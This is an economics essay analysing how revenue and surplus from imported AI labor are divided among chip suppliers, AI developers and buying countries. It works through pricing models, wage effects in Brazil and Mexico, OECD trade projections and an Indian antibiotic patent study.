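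Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't fully comparable. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙. Anthropic replies that it sets the price and provides the service, so accounting rules call for counting the full amount. The choice affects revenue and profit margin but not profit.

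Investors are paying part of the cost of AI labor. OpenAI's customers, including those abroad, cover less than half of its spending. Much of the rest goes toward future models, so individual tasks may still sell for more than they cost to run. But importing economies benefit from that spending before they pay for it. They could lose some of the benefit later if developers stop expanding and raise prices to recover their losses.

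Few public figures on exports are available. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or roughly $1.5 billion, came from outside the United States. If that share stayed the same, its exports would have reached roughly $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The results reported for OpenAI do not separate exports from domestic sales.

The foreign share of use can be much larger than the foreign share of revenue. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. Subscriptions of all kinds made up less than 20 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so consumers bring in relatively little money. Foreign consumers could therefore get considerable value from AI labor while adding little to recorded US exports.

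### How scarce chips move the profit to suppliers

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI models, earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is more than twice the combined third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia can earn so much more than developers take in because cloud companies are buying chips now for AI work they expect to sell in later years. If demand for that work falls short, the cloud companies and their investors will not recover from AI customers all the money they paid Nvidia.

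The earlier example assumed that developers could buy computing for a task at its cost of 10. If a single chip supplier sets the price instead, it earns the most by charging developers 55, whether there is one developer or a thousand. Developers then add their own markup, which depends on how many of them there are. The shares below are again percentages of the largest possible surplus of 4,050.

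| Cournot developers | Price of a task | Chip supplier's share | Developers' share | Buyers' share | Surplus nobody gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5 | 25% | 13% | 6% | 56% |
| 3 | 66.3 | 38% | 9% | 14% | 39% |
| Very many | 55 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

More competition among developers helps buyers, but it helps the chip supplier even more. With three developers, buyers keep 56 percent when compute sells at cost, but only 14 percent when the chip supplier adds a markup. The worst case for buyers is one monopolist selling to another, because each adds a markup and ignores the sales the other loses. Akimitsu traces this result, called double marginalization, to a 1950 paper by Joseph Spengler. If the two monopolists merged, they would charge 55 instead of 77.5 and earn more in total.

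Nvidia's position is weaker than a sole supplier's because Google designs its own AI chips and leases some to Anthropic. But Google's chips also need advanced manufacturing, packaging and memory. TSMC in Taiwan does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging, according to Akimitsu, and three companies make all of the high-bandwidth memory. Designing another chip therefore does little to ease a shortage if it depends on the same factories.

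One of those shortages is of wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of N3, one of TSMC's advanced manufacturing processes. AI chips used 9 percent of N3 output in 2025, and SemiAnalysis projected they would use 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. By then, making more AI chips would require more factories, because there would be little other N3 production left to displace.

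Who earns the rent from a shortage depends on the contracts. Suppose there are only enough chips for 45 tasks, so the market price of a task is 55. A developer with an old contract for compute at 10 per task earns 45 on each task, while a developer that rents at the market rate pays close to 55 and earns almost nothing. Anthropic is in both positions because it has cheaper compute under multi-year contracts and expensive compute rented at short notice.

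Garicano and Saa-Requejo claim that the rent is flowing to TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia. But they also write that Nvidia and TSMC ration their output and charge far less than scarce chips are worth, to help the market grow. If so, some of the rent goes to the cloud companies and developers that get the chips. The manufacturers could claim more of it by raising prices when contracts come up for renewal.

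Long contracts can protect suppliers if AI later becomes cheap. Anthropic, for example, would still owe its suppliers if AI prices fell faster than sales grew. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra puts the amount due within a year of September 2026 at $69.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

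The profits from hardware go mainly to companies in a few economies. Nvidia, the memory maker Micron and the largest cloud companies are American. TSMC is Taiwanese, and the other two makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo also mention suppliers in Japan and Germany. South Korea also imports AI, and Malay Mail reported that its people use Claude more per person than Americans do.

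A near-monopoly on an input doesn't always bring large profits. China produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium, giving the market an HHI of 9,804, but gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. If it made up 0.1 percent of the cost, a tenfold increase in its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.9 percent. Akimitsu therefore sees a loss of supply as the main danger.

### What frontier and open-weight models cost

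Developers usually quote prices per million tokens and charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, which it sells for long and demanding projects. Each model's input price is one fifth of its output price. MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model when Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote in the first half of 2026, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, so Fable's price is more than forty times as high.

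The cost of a completed task may differ much less between models than the price per token does, because a weaker model can need more attempts and more correction. An AI agent can also call a model many times for a single task. If developers halve the price per token but agents use three times as many tokens, the task costs 50 percent more.

Competition seems to be lowering the price of new models. Opus 5.5 costs 20 percent less per output token than Opus 4.6 did. OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to attract business customers, according to 金融界. Anthropic estimates that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is only about 3 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, and revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

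Prices fall much faster for work of a fixed difficulty. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a given score on various tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across all the tests and scores, prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. Even at the slowest rate, work that costs $25 today would cost less than $3 in a year.

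The benefit to an importing economy therefore depends on what it buys. A company that needs the same kind of invoices processed every year can move to cheaper models and soon pay very little. A company that always wants the best model for its research will save much less, though it gets a better product. Comparing models by test scores may also exaggerate the fall in prices, since a cheap model can match an older one on a test and still be less reliable at real work.

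### Why developers may not keep the value

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that most of the value of AI will not go to its developers, because customers can switch models easily, hardware suppliers control the scarce inputs, and the companies that use AI have to do the hard work of reorganizing themselves. On this view, an importing economy could keep a large part of the surplus without training a frontier model.

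A company that buys AI labor can change supplier without losing a social network, whereas people find Facebook hard to leave because their friends are there. The company usually also keeps the data it used to adapt a model. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook could switch because another frontier developer offered something comparable, so the case provides little evidence about whether companies would accept a much weaker model.

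Many buyers have so far been willing to pay for the best models, even with cheap open-weight models available. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would answer that the alternatives still limit what Anthropic can charge, even if customers stay. But spending would hardly have grown so quickly if cheaper models could do the same work at a similar effective cost.

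The gap between open and closed models may also be growing. The reader who replied to their essay argued this from a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models. The reader also thought that Chinese developers had published inflated results. Kostanyan, writing in September, thinks the gap is narrowing. The CAISI evaluation came before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so it doesn't show where the best open-weight models stand now.

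A growing gap would not remove the price ceiling on routine work such as processing invoices. The gap matters most where a better result is worth a lot, such as when two companies race to find the same drug or fix a security flaw. If importing economies gain mostly from routine work, they can keep much of the surplus even if they pay high prices for the hardest tasks.

Leading developers could also pull ahead by learning from their customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Google, which used its larger search volume to improve its results and attract more searches. They doubt that AI developers can do this as easily, because the most useful data stays on customers' servers and contracts usually forbid training on it. They say coding may be an exception. But the companies that build products on top of models may be the ones that learn. Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on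 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, so its maker can improve the model without passing what it learns to a frontier developer.

A more extreme possibility is that AI systems speed up AI research itself. In its November 2 prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Eight days later, it said it had met that definition, based mainly on what it expected from future models. If the developer with the best model can improve it fastest, rivals and open-weight models might fall too far behind to limit its prices. But if several developers speed up together, competition could continue at a faster pace.

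The argument about reorganization depends on the claim that a lack of intelligence rarely holds organizations back. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe a tax authority that uses AI to find suspected fraud. An existing model can do much of the analysis, but officials must still justify each decision legally and allow appeals, and a slightly better model helps little with either. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also note that, starting in 2009, the United States spent $27 billion on digital hospital records, yet more than a decade later physicians spent about half their day filling them in.

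If reorganizing is difficult, the companies that manage it can keep the savings until their rivals catch up. After that, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. The importing economy gains in both cases if the companies and customers are local. But foreign firms can also sell the reorganization as a service. PwC is building Claude into its work for clients, and Anthropic's move into contract review shows that a developer can sell a finished service as well as the model behind it. AI agents may also get better at redesigning the work themselves, in which case more of the value could go to their suppliers.

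### Barring Chinese open-weight models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a US ban on Chinese models could remove much of the competition that limits frontier prices in the country. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customize. The report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs called this adoption a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

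A ban's effect on prices would depend on what the affected buyers could use instead. Suppose a Chinese model does the work at an effective cost of 30 and the best other open-weight model costs 50. With only one frontier developer, banning the Chinese model lets that developer raise its price from 30 to 50, and buyers' share of the surplus falls from 60 to 31 percent. If three frontier developers compete as in Cournot's model, the price rises only to 32.5 and buyers keep 56 percent. A ban therefore costs buyers much more when frontier developers compete weakly.

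The proposed restrictions would not cover most US companies. Some might still stop using Chinese models altogether, because keeping separate systems for federal and private work is expensive. Security concerns vary with how a company uses a model. Fireworks, an American host, runs Kimi K3 in the United States without retaining customers' data, which reduces the risk that data will reach China but doesn't rule out hidden flaws in the model.

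Buyers in other countries could keep using Chinese models, so the price ceiling there would not rise at first. American developers might charge less abroad than at home if they could stop foreign customers from reselling access. Over time, losing American customers could leave Chinese developers with less money to train new models, which would weaken the alternative for everyone. The House chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. If it did, and companies abroad could download them, importing economies would have a second source of cheap AI labor.

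## What imported AI does to income and wages in the buying country

The bookkeeping example treated the price of the imported task and the value of the bookkeeper's new work as fixed, and the country's gain depended on both. In a whole economy, the two affect each other. Displaced workers compete for other jobs and push wages down. Lower wages limit what a foreign developer can charge, since its customers could go back to hiring people. The developer's income also goes abroad, so residents can't spend it on local services. Athey and Scott Morton built one model to trace these effects, and Levy Yeyati built another.

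### When cheaper AI always raises national income

Athey and Scott Morton start with a country that makes two goods with skilled and unskilled workers and trades both at fixed world prices. One of the two also takes imported AI. National income is the value of the goods minus the bill for AI. Producers have already chosen the cheapest methods, so a small change in the price of AI affects national income only through the cost of the AI they already buy:

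d*Y*/d*p* = −*M*

Here *Y* is national income, *p* is the price of AI and *M* is the quantity imported. A large price increase costs somewhat less than the formula implies, because buyers respond by importing less.

In this benchmark, everyone finds work, and the country can sell as much as it makes without lowering the world price. Cheaper AI always makes the country as a whole richer, but it lowers one group's wages. If the industry that uses AI relies more on skilled workers than the other industry does, cheaper AI raises skilled wages and lowers unskilled wages. A higher AI price would then help unskilled workers, which fits the common view that people who lose work to a machine would be better off if the machine cost more.

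### An economy that sells only to itself

Athey and Scott Morton's main model has two sectors, one that can use AI and one that can't. Both sell only to residents, who spend a fixed share of their income on each. The first sector has many firms offering slightly different services, such as accountants with different specialties. Without AI, these firms need both skilled and unskilled workers. A firm that adopts AI still needs some skilled workers but no unskilled ones.

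The displaced workers move to the other sector, where each additional worker adds less than the one before, so unskilled wages fall.

The foreign supplier can charge each firm a usage fee and an access fee. Firms also pay a fixed domestic fee, such as a license, which goes back to households. New firms open until these fixed fees use up their profits.

Suppose residents spend 8,000 on the sector and firms set prices 25% above their labor and AI costs. Then 6,400 goes to labor and AI, and 1,600 is left for fixed fees. If each firm pays a domestic fee of 2 and no access fee, the 1,600 supports 800 firms. Adding an access fee of 2 per firm cuts the number to 400 and sends half of the 1,600 abroad. Residents lose income and have fewer varieties to choose from. In the model, the loss of variety makes them worse off even if each remaining firm charges the same price as before.

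### The highest fees that firms will pay

Firms will use AI only if it is at least as profitable as using people when their rivals use AI. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest fees that meet this condition the adoption frontier:

highest usage fee = *H* × (*F*/(*F* + *A*))^(1/(σ − 1)) − *S*

*H* is the cost of doing a unit of work with people, *S* is the cost of the skilled labor that firms still need when they use AI, *F* is the domestic fee, and *A* is the access fee. σ measures how readily customers switch between firms, and a value of 5 produces the markup of one quarter. If *H* is 100, *S* is 20 and there is no access fee, the supplier can charge up to 80 per unit. The table shows what happens when the supplier adds an access fee while wages and spending stay fixed.

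| Access fee | Highest usage fee | Number of firms | Supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 800 | 5,120 |
| 2 | 64 | 400 | 5,678 |
| 6 | 51 | 200 | 5,790 |
| 14 | 39 | 100 | 5,647 |

A monopolist usually has no reason to charge less than the frontier allows. Here residents spend the same amount on the sector at any price, so a higher usage fee gives the supplier a larger share of that spending. AI makes up 60 percent of firms' costs at a usage fee of 30 and 80 percent at a fee of 80. The supplier can keep raising the fee until firms would rather go back to using people. In the earlier example with tasks of different value, a monopolist stopped at 55 because a higher price would have lost too many sales.

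The main force that could make the supplier stop short of the frontier is a fall in national income, which reduces spending on everything. Athey and Scott Morton find that this matters little if skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in the other sector. It matters more if that sector needs them in nearly fixed proportions, in which case the supplier may stop short.

The table also shows why capping one fee raises the other. Suppose the supplier charges an access fee of 6 and a usage fee of 51, and the government caps the usage fee at 39. The supplier can raise the access fee to 14 and lose only 2.5 percent of its revenue. Each firm's service becomes cheaper, but half the firms disappear. In this example the two effects cancel exactly, so customers gain nothing. If the government bans access fees instead, the usage fee rises to 80.

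In Oi's amusement park model, an admission fee takes money from visitors without reducing the number of rides taken, because the number of visitors is fixed. When firms can choose whether to open, an access fee also does harm by keeping some from opening.

At every point on the frontier, customers are only as well off as they would be if firms still used people at current wages. Those wages are lower than before AI arrived, so the supplier can't charge as much. If displacement lowers *H* from 100 to 85, the highest usage fee without an access fee falls from 80 to 65.

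### How displaced workers can lose twice

Unskilled workers lose when AI arrives if their wages fall by more than they save on the service AI makes cheaper. They can lose again if the supplier later raises its usage fee, because the service becomes more expensive but firms still don't hire the workers back. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm."

The second loss can be large. The higher fee raises the cost of a unit from 50 to 100. If residents spend half their income on the service and the two kinds of workers are interchangeable in the other sector, both groups' real wages fall by 29 percent.

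If skilled and unskilled workers instead complement each other, unskilled workers may lose less or even gain from the higher fee. The AI-using sector shrinks and releases skilled workers, who make unskilled workers in the other sector more productive. If the fee rises above the frontier, firms hire people again. The second loss therefore depends on AI being so much cheaper than people that firms keep using it even after a large price increase.

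Double harm is also possible in the benchmark with two traded goods, but only if the industry first switches to a method that needs mostly skilled workers and then, as AI becomes cheaper still, to one that again relies more on unskilled workers. A price increase at that point shrinks an industry that unskilled workers depend on. Athey and Scott Morton show with a numerical example that this can happen, but they give no evidence that it has happened.

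Where firms adopt AI gradually, a higher price can protect workers by slowing adoption. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) conclude from US data that a developer concerned mainly with labor-market stability should at first charge more than the profit-maximizing price, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. A developer that cares about overall welfare should charge closer to marginal cost.

### What it takes for the whole country to lose

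Athey and Scott Morton find that cheap AI usually raises national welfare in their main model, although unskilled workers tend to lose. The country as a whole loses only if the supplier charges high fees, its profits stay abroad, displaced workers add little in their new jobs, and the AI-using sector cannot make up for this by exporting more.

Most of the world does import its AI. *AI-as-a-Service* (Quach and Huang 2026), a study for an organization that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, cites an estimate that imports could meet up to 78 percent of demand in countries that import more AI than they export. The assumption of a monopolist that charges access fees is less realistic, because several developers compete and Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from usage fees. Athey and Scott Morton describe their work as a research agenda and don't estimate the size of the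 losses in any actual country.

Neither sector in the main model exports, so the model has no source of foreign currency to pay the AI supplier. Levy Yeyati's model includes exports, which change the result.

### Paying for AI with exports

Levy Yeyati sets the price of AI by the rule introduced earlier, here with ζ for the supplier's share of the saving:

*P* = ζ × (human cost) + (1 − ζ) × (AI cost)

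The rule comes from standard bargaining theory, in which the supplier and buyer choose the price that maximizes (supplier's gain)^ζ × (buyer's gain)^(1 − ζ). If a task costs 100 with a person and 10 with AI, the price is 23.5 when ζ is 0.15 and 55 when it is 0.5.

The economy has three parts. Traded sectors sell abroad as well as at home. Local services, such as accounting for domestic clients, can use AI but sell only at home. Personal services and care still need people. Workers displaced from one part look for jobs in the others, and wages fall until they reach a floor, the lowest pay people will accept. After that, further displacement leaves people without paid work.

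The country can't borrow more to pay for AI, so what it produces in traded sectors must cover both its own use of traded goods and its AI bill. In Levy Yeyati's Brazilian data, households spend 36.4 percent of their budget on traded goods and services and 35.4 percent on local services that could use AI. Total income *E* then follows from

*E* = (1 − *a*) × *T*/(0.364 + 0.354 × *b*)

*T* is the value of traded output, *a* is the share of revenue that traded sectors pay for foreign AI, and *b* is the share that local services pay.

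Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the tasks in Brazil's local services. The formula gives *b* as about 0.1, so traded output would have to grow by 10 percent to keep national income from falling. But in this model, cheaper accounting for local clients doesn't make exports cheaper to produce, so traded output stays the same and national income falls by 9 percent.

If AI instead takes over a fifth of the tasks in traded sectors, *a* is about 0.12, and output in those sectors must grow by 13 percent to keep national income from falling. In this case, AI does lower the cost of exports. At a price of 55, output grows by 18 percent and national income rises by 4 percent. At a price of 80, output grows by 6 percent and national income falls by 6 percent.

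Latin America exports few digital services that could benefit in this way. Rovira (2026) reports that the region generates 14 percent of global AI traffic but only 1.6 percent of exports of information and communication services. It would have to pay for much of its AI with other exports. South Korea and Malaysia are better placed to pay for AI because they can sell memory chips and chip packaging to the AI industry.

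### When income falls but consumption rises

People can sometimes buy more even though they earn less, because AI makes local services cheaper. The table again assumes that AI does a fifth of the tasks in Brazil's local services and that wages are already at the floor. It uses Levy Yeyati's formulas and Brazilian data.

| Price of AI (human cost = 100) | Change in national income | Change in consumption |
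|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9% | +2% |
| 23.5 | −9% | −1% |
| 55 | −9% | −4% |

Income falls by the same amount whatever the price of imported AI, because local firms buy proportionally more of it when it gets cheaper, so their total spending on it stays the same. A lower price helps residents as consumers but doesn't restore the income they lost as workers and owners.

Levy Yeyati also measures value added at constant prices, the quantity of goods and services a country produces minus the AI it imports. As long as the price of AI doesn't change, this measure moves in the same direction as consumption when firms adopt a little more AI. In Brazil, value added falls if AI costs more than about 14.5 percent of what a worker costs in local services, or more than about 66 percent in traded sectors.

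If AI costs the supplier almost nothing to run, its price as a fraction of the human cost equals the supplier's share, ζ. Levy Yeyati uses this case to derive thresholds for ζ of about 0.15 in local services and 0.66 in traded sectors. Above these thresholds, further adoption lowers value added no matter how cheap AI is to run. If AI costs 10 percent as much to run as a person costs, the thresholds fall to about 0.05 and 0.62. At prices of 23.5 and 55 percent of the human cost, further adoption therefore lowers value added in local services and raises it in traded sectors.

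### How much weight the Brazilian thresholds can bear

The thresholds apply only once wages have fallen to the floor. While wages are above it, displaced workers find other jobs at lower pay, and adoption that saves costs raises value added. When Levy Yeyati sets the floor a quarter or a half below the starting wage, consumption losses become less common, and in some cases no supplier share examined produces one.

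The household spending and income data come from 2014, before generative AI. Levy Yeyati has no data on suppliers' costs, their bargaining shares or how many tasks AI has taken over, and instead tests a range of values for each. The results therefore describe conditions under which Brazil would lose and are not evidence that it is losing now.

Mexico's thresholds are 0.17 for local services and 0.45 for traded sectors. The 0.45 figure depends on an assumption about how easily exports can grow. In the Mexican data, a large share of traded revenue goes to profits and other non-wage income, and Levy Yeyati treats all of it as a return on resources that can't expand. Under that assumption, a 1 percent fall in the cost of performing tasks raises traded output by 0.26 percent in Mexico, compared with 1.4 percent in Brazil. But profits aren't always a return on a fixed resource. If Mexican exports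 responded as strongly as US manufacturing does in the alternative estimates Levy Yeyati borrows, the traded-sector threshold would be about 0.7 to 0.8.

The threshold for local services varies less, staying between 0.14 and 0.30 across both countries, two reference years and several ways of classifying industries and measuring labor income. The finding that local services are riskier than traded sectors is therefore more reliable than any particular number. However, Levy Yeyati's model omits purchases between sectors, such as a factory hiring a local accountant. The finding would weaken if cheaper local services also made exports cheaper through such purchases.

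### Why AI may cost more when contracts come up for renewal

A country that uses imported AI for a kind of work may lose the skills to do that work well. If AI does the bookkeeping, for example, firms train fewer bookkeepers and experienced ones retire, so it becomes more expensive to go back to using people. Under Levy Yeyati's pricing rule, that higher cost lets the AI supplier charge more when the contract is renewed.

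Suppose bookkeepers become a fifth less productive, so a task that cost 100 when done by a person now costs 125. If the share ζ is 0.5, the price of AI rises from 55 to 67.5. If ζ is 0.15, it rises only from 23.5 to about 27. If the supplier's cost also falls from 10 to 2, the price falls to about 20 when ζ is 0.15 but still rises, to 63.5, when ζ is 0.5.

Firms may see this coming and adopt AI anyway. They all draw on the same pool of skilled workers, so a single accounting firm that kept its trainees would pay the full cost of doing so and barely affect the price it later paid for AI. It is therefore sensible for each firm to adopt AI, even though everyone's position is weaker when they all do.

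The country's total spending on AI may not show the harm from a price increase. If local firms spend 5,500 on AI both before and after the price per task rises from 55 to 67.5, they get about 81 tasks instead of 100. The supplier does less work for the same money and keeps more of it as profit.

Earlier technology gave buyers more protection. Quach and Huang point out that a firm that bought packaged software could usually keep using its copy after it stopped dealing with the seller. A hosted AI model stops working when the contract ends, so a buyer that refuses a bad offer must find a replacement immediately.

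Suppliers that expect high profits at renewal will compete for customers with low introductory prices. With enough competition, these discounts could offset the later price increases. The buying country would then save money early and pay more later, which is a problem if it spends the early savings.

Athey and Scott Morton raise the loss of capability as a question for future research, and Levy Yeyati shows how it would affect prices. None of them measures how quickly skills disappear. The problem is probably smaller for routine bookkeeping, which people can relearn fairly quickly, than for work that takes years of practice.

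### If displaced workers find productive work

The strongest reason to doubt these losses is that people have usually found new work after earlier technologies displaced them. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites research showing that most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Levy Yeyati's model allows no new tasks for people, so it can't show this kind of recovery.

But new occupations took decades to develop, and displaced workers can lose income in the meantime. The same paper cites a study of industrial robots in the United States, where one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 percent and the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points. Earlier machines also left most office work to people. If AI can also do many of the new tasks, past recoveries are a weaker guide to future ones.

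Imported AI's effect on workers depends on what kind of jobs they have, as well as whether they have one. More than two thirds of workers in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras have informal jobs, without legal protections or social insurance. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* models a Latin American economy in which the price of imported AI falls by 1 percent. In the model, if AI replaces formal workers, many of them move into informal work. If AI instead makes formal workers more productive, formal employment, wages and investment all grow.

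The paper assumes each case in turn and doesn't estimate which is closer to the truth. It cites a 2024 study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that supports the more optimistic one. The study found that 2 to 5 percent of jobs in the region faced a serious risk of automation, while 8 to 14 percent could become more productive. It came out before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own, so it may understate the risk of replacement. *AI meets trade* (2026) also projects gains for richer countries, with AI adding 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to income growth per person in OECD and G20 economies.

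The higher the price of AI, the more productive the new work has to be. In the bookkeeping example, almost any steady job would be enough at a price of 23.5, but at 90 the bookkeeper would have to find work nearly as valuable as the old job. Expensive AI therefore makes the country much more dependent on displaced workers finding productive jobs.

### If competition keeps prices low

Competition could keep the supplier's share of the saving near zero, and there is good evidence that it limits prices. Quach and Huang report that prices per token have fallen by more than 90 percent across models of different ability, and cite an estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 80 percent in two years. Several developers have taken turns offering the best combination of price and performance.

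Falling prices aren't enough to estimate ζ, the share of the cost saving that the seller keeps, because costs have been falling too. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, which allows a rough estimate. If it charged 1.72 times its cost for a task that costs 10 to do with AI and 100 with a person, the price would be about 17 and ζ would be 0.08. The true markup is probably higher. Part of the markup pays for training, but that money also leaves the importing country.

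Even a share of 0.08 would put the price above Brazil's threshold of 14.5 for local services. If AI cost 20 to run, value added would fall even with ζ at zero. The effect on the importing economy depends on how the price of AI compares with the cost of a person, and competition can't keep the price below the cost of running the model for long. If the cost of a task fell to 1, the same markup would give a price of 1.7, far below the threshold. Falling costs may therefore do more than tougher competition to protect consumption in importing economies.

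In Levy Yeyati's model, competition also can't prevent the loss of income when wages are at the floor. Even when AI is sold at cost, Brazilian income in the example falls by 9 percent, although consumption rises. Only productive new work or higher exports can replace the lost income.

Competition is a much better remedy for double harm and the renewal problem. A single supplier can double its usage fee without losing customers, but a developer with close rivals would lose them. If an accounting firm can get the same work from a rival for 30, including the cost of switching, it won't pay 67.5 just because local bookkeepers have lost their skills.

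This protection has to last until the contract comes up for renewal. An open-weight model can help, because a buyer that has downloaded it can keep running it even if the developer disappears. Quach and Huang estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, which is a small gap for routine work. The buyer still needs hardware, and the parameters of DeepSeek's R1 alone take up about 671 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips. A small accounting firm would have to rent that capacity from a cloud company, but it could move the model to another provider if the price went up.

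## What trade in services and patents shows

The models in the previous section follow one importing economy. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has modeled AI's effect on the whole world economy, with more favorable results. In *AI meets trade*, every OECD and G20 country gains, partly because the model leaves out the supply of AI, so nobody in it pays for AI.

### How the OECD model divides the gains

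The model starts from experiments in which AI raised workers' performance by 14 percent in customer service and 56 percent in coding. It multiplies an average gain of 30 percent by the share of a sector's tasks that AI can help with and by the expected rise in the share of firms using AI. If AI can help with 60 percent of the tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the sector's productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 7 percent, over ten years. The projections run from about 1 percent in manual industries such as fishing to over 10 percent in services such as finance.

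Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of firms in OECD countries used AI in their core business in 2024, ranging from 0.2 percent in Mexico to 7 percent in Ireland. The income gains of 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year mentioned earlier come from their model's central scenario, in which AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did. After ten years, income would be about 1 percent higher at the bottom of that range and 10 percent higher at the top. Differences in adoption explain most of the gap. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even the countries that gain least would gain 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year instead of 0.1.

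The productivity gains then spread through a network of 76 countries and 45 sectors. A German household gains from domestic adoption when it lowers German carmakers' costs, and from foreign adoption when it lowers the costs of Turkish carmakers. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe, and sometimes more in Latin America. A third effect, which can be positive or negative, comes from producers winning sales from foreign competitors or losing sales to them.

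However, a country gains little from other countries' adoption of AI if it doesn't adopt AI itself. Filippucci and colleagues ran the model again for each country, assuming that country alone did not adopt AI. The typical OECD country then gained only 0.03 points a year, because its producers' lost sales almost canceled the benefit of cheaper imports. For Britain, which specializes in finance, and Israel, which specializes in IT services, the lost sales subtracted about 0.2 points a year.

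The model can't produce the worst outcomes from the previous section because it assumes that displaced workers find other jobs. It also uses trade patterns from 2019. Its adoption figures for Latin America are estimates based on factors such as internet use and skills, because comparable surveys were not available.

### Adding the price of AI

*AI meets trade* leaves out AI suppliers, arguing that competition among them should pass the gains on to users, but that this might fail if strong and lasting monopolies emerged. But even when AI is sold at cost, an importing country still has to pay foreigners for it.

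Suppose the model projects a gain of 0.5 points a year for a country that imports all its AI, all of it from labor that AI saves at home. If AI costs 17 percent as much as the labor it saves, the rough estimate based on Anthropic's accounts, the country keeps about 0.42 points. If AI costs 55 percent as much, it keeps 0.23, and at 90 percent it keeps 0.05. These figures hold adoption fixed, but a high price would also slow adoption, and the country would lose some of the gain altogether.

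Market power among the firms that use AI would also reduce the gain from cheaper imports. The model assumes nearly perfect competition within each sector, so a foreign insurer that saves 10 per policy cuts its price by about 10. A monopolist facing the straight-line demand of the earlier examples would cut its price by only 5.

The countries that sell AI would do better than the model projects, since they would receive the payments. The United States is already near the top of the model's range because it adopts AI quickly and has large finance and technology sectors. Income from AI exports would widen its lead over countries that only buy AI.

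### Antibiotics in India

Patented medicines offer evidence of how market power affects an importing country. Like AI models, they cost a great deal to develop and little to supply. From 1972 to 2005, India did not recognize patents on medicines themselves, so Indian companies could legally copy drugs that were under patent elsewhere. A World Trade Organization agreement then required India to introduce such patents.

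In *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals* (2006), Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia estimated what would happen if the local copies disappeared. They studied quinolones, a family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin, using monthly prices and sales from 1999 and 2000. They sorted the data into seven groups by drug and by whether the maker was Indian or foreign.

Chaudhuri and colleagues first estimated how buyers divided their spending between quinolones and other families of antibiotics, and then among the seven groups of quinolones. A 1 percent rise in the price of all quinolones reduced the quantity sold by about 1.1 percent. Buyers switched readily between different Indian-made drugs, often more readily than between Indian and foreign versions of the same drug. From these responses, the researchers worked out the lowest production costs consistent with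 the prices firms charged. They could then remove the Indian products and calculate what the remaining sellers would charge.

| Indian products removed | Buyers' loss | Indian makers' loss | Foreign makers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin only | 7.32 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Ciprofloxacin, ofloxacin and norfloxacin | 12.53 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| All four drugs | 17.81 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| All four drugs, with prices held at their old level | 11.35 | 2.34 | 0.88 |

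If all four Indian copies left the market and prices were free to rise, India would lose about $450 million a year, more than eight times the $53 million the foreign companies would gain. On these numbers, India would be far better off paying the foreign companies $53 million a year to let the copies stay on the market.

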